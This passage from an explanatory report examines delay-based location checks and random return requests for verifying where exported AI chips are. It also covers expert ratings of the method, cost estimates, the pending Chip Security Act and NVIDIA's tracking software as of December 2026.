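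A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If an owner has moved 1,000 of 10,000 chips abroad, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Removing 30 chips is a small burden for a site that size. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year.

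The deadline limits distance only very loosely. A cargo plane can fly from Shanghai to Tokyo in a few hours, so an owner might get the chip back in time. The method relies on the difficulty of removing a chip and getting it through customs without leaving a trace. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established carrier, to make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. Embassy staff would also have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

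BIS could combine return requests with timing checks. A chip can't answer challenges while it is unplugged and on its way to the embassy, so if a landmark challenges it then and receives a valid signature, someone has a copy of its key. A careful owner would switch off the decoy for that chip, but an owner running a decoy for thousands of chips might forget.

### How effective the experts think it is

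Avellar and Grunewald rate timing "High" for effectiveness, the same as on-site inspections. By their definition, brokers, companies that hide behind intermediaries, and well-resourced organisations linked to a state would all find it difficult to evade. They base the rating on judgment, not tests. They accept that owners can evade timing by adding delay, leasing dark fibre or taking over landmarks, and recommend using it as a first line of detection, with inspections to follow up anything suspicious.

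The rating is reasonable for brokers and shell companies. If the limits are strict and the landmarks are honest, these owners would have to copy keys to evade timing, and many of them probably can't. The rating is harder to justify for organisations linked to a state. Avellar and Grunewald give a "Medium" rating to methods that a sophisticated adversary can evade. Copying the key defeats even the strictest limit, but they don't include it in their list of ways to evade timing.

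*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes a much stronger adversary, a state that holds the chips and might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It judges that existing chips are probably not secure against such a state and says it is unclear how well the H100's key is protected. In November 2024 it estimated that secure on-chip location checks were at least two years away, and it favoured physical inspections until then. It aims to make violations a hundred times more expensive or slower, whereas export enforcement can benefit from a much smaller increase.

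IAPS takes a position between these two. It accepts that determined adversaries could probably defeat the method, but compares it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled spammers get through. It expects timing to deter companies that fear being caught, and to add expense and some risk of exposure for those that don't.

CSET favours timing despite its shortcomings. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that it had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, in which physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing. Inspections could detect more per dollar among owners with copied keys, because further timing would find nothing while an inspector could still find an empty rack.

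The expense is small compared with the value of the chips. IAPS estimated in its original study that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even at the higher estimate, cost is less of an obstacle than keeping the key secure.

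### The law and NVIDIA's software in December 2026

The Chip Security Act had not become law by December 5, 2026, but its prospects were good. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists it as one of three chip bills Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills, and that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on December 3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* predicted that Congress would pass three such measures by the end of the year.

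The committee version of the bill, as quoted by Rehman, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism does not have to use timed replies. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America.

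A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Singapore over the Internet, and the chip would pass every location check. A US rule issued in November restricts such rentals separately, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

NVIDIA has already begun to use its own tracking software. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company was developing a location check based on communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, to appear first on its Blackwell chips. They cite an NVIDIA announcement that calls the software opt-in, so an owner who wants to hide a chip's location could decline to use it. On December 3, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the company had "developed and deployed" a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Huang did not explain in his written testimony, *Statement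 of Jensen Huang* (2026), how the technology works or whether it times replies.
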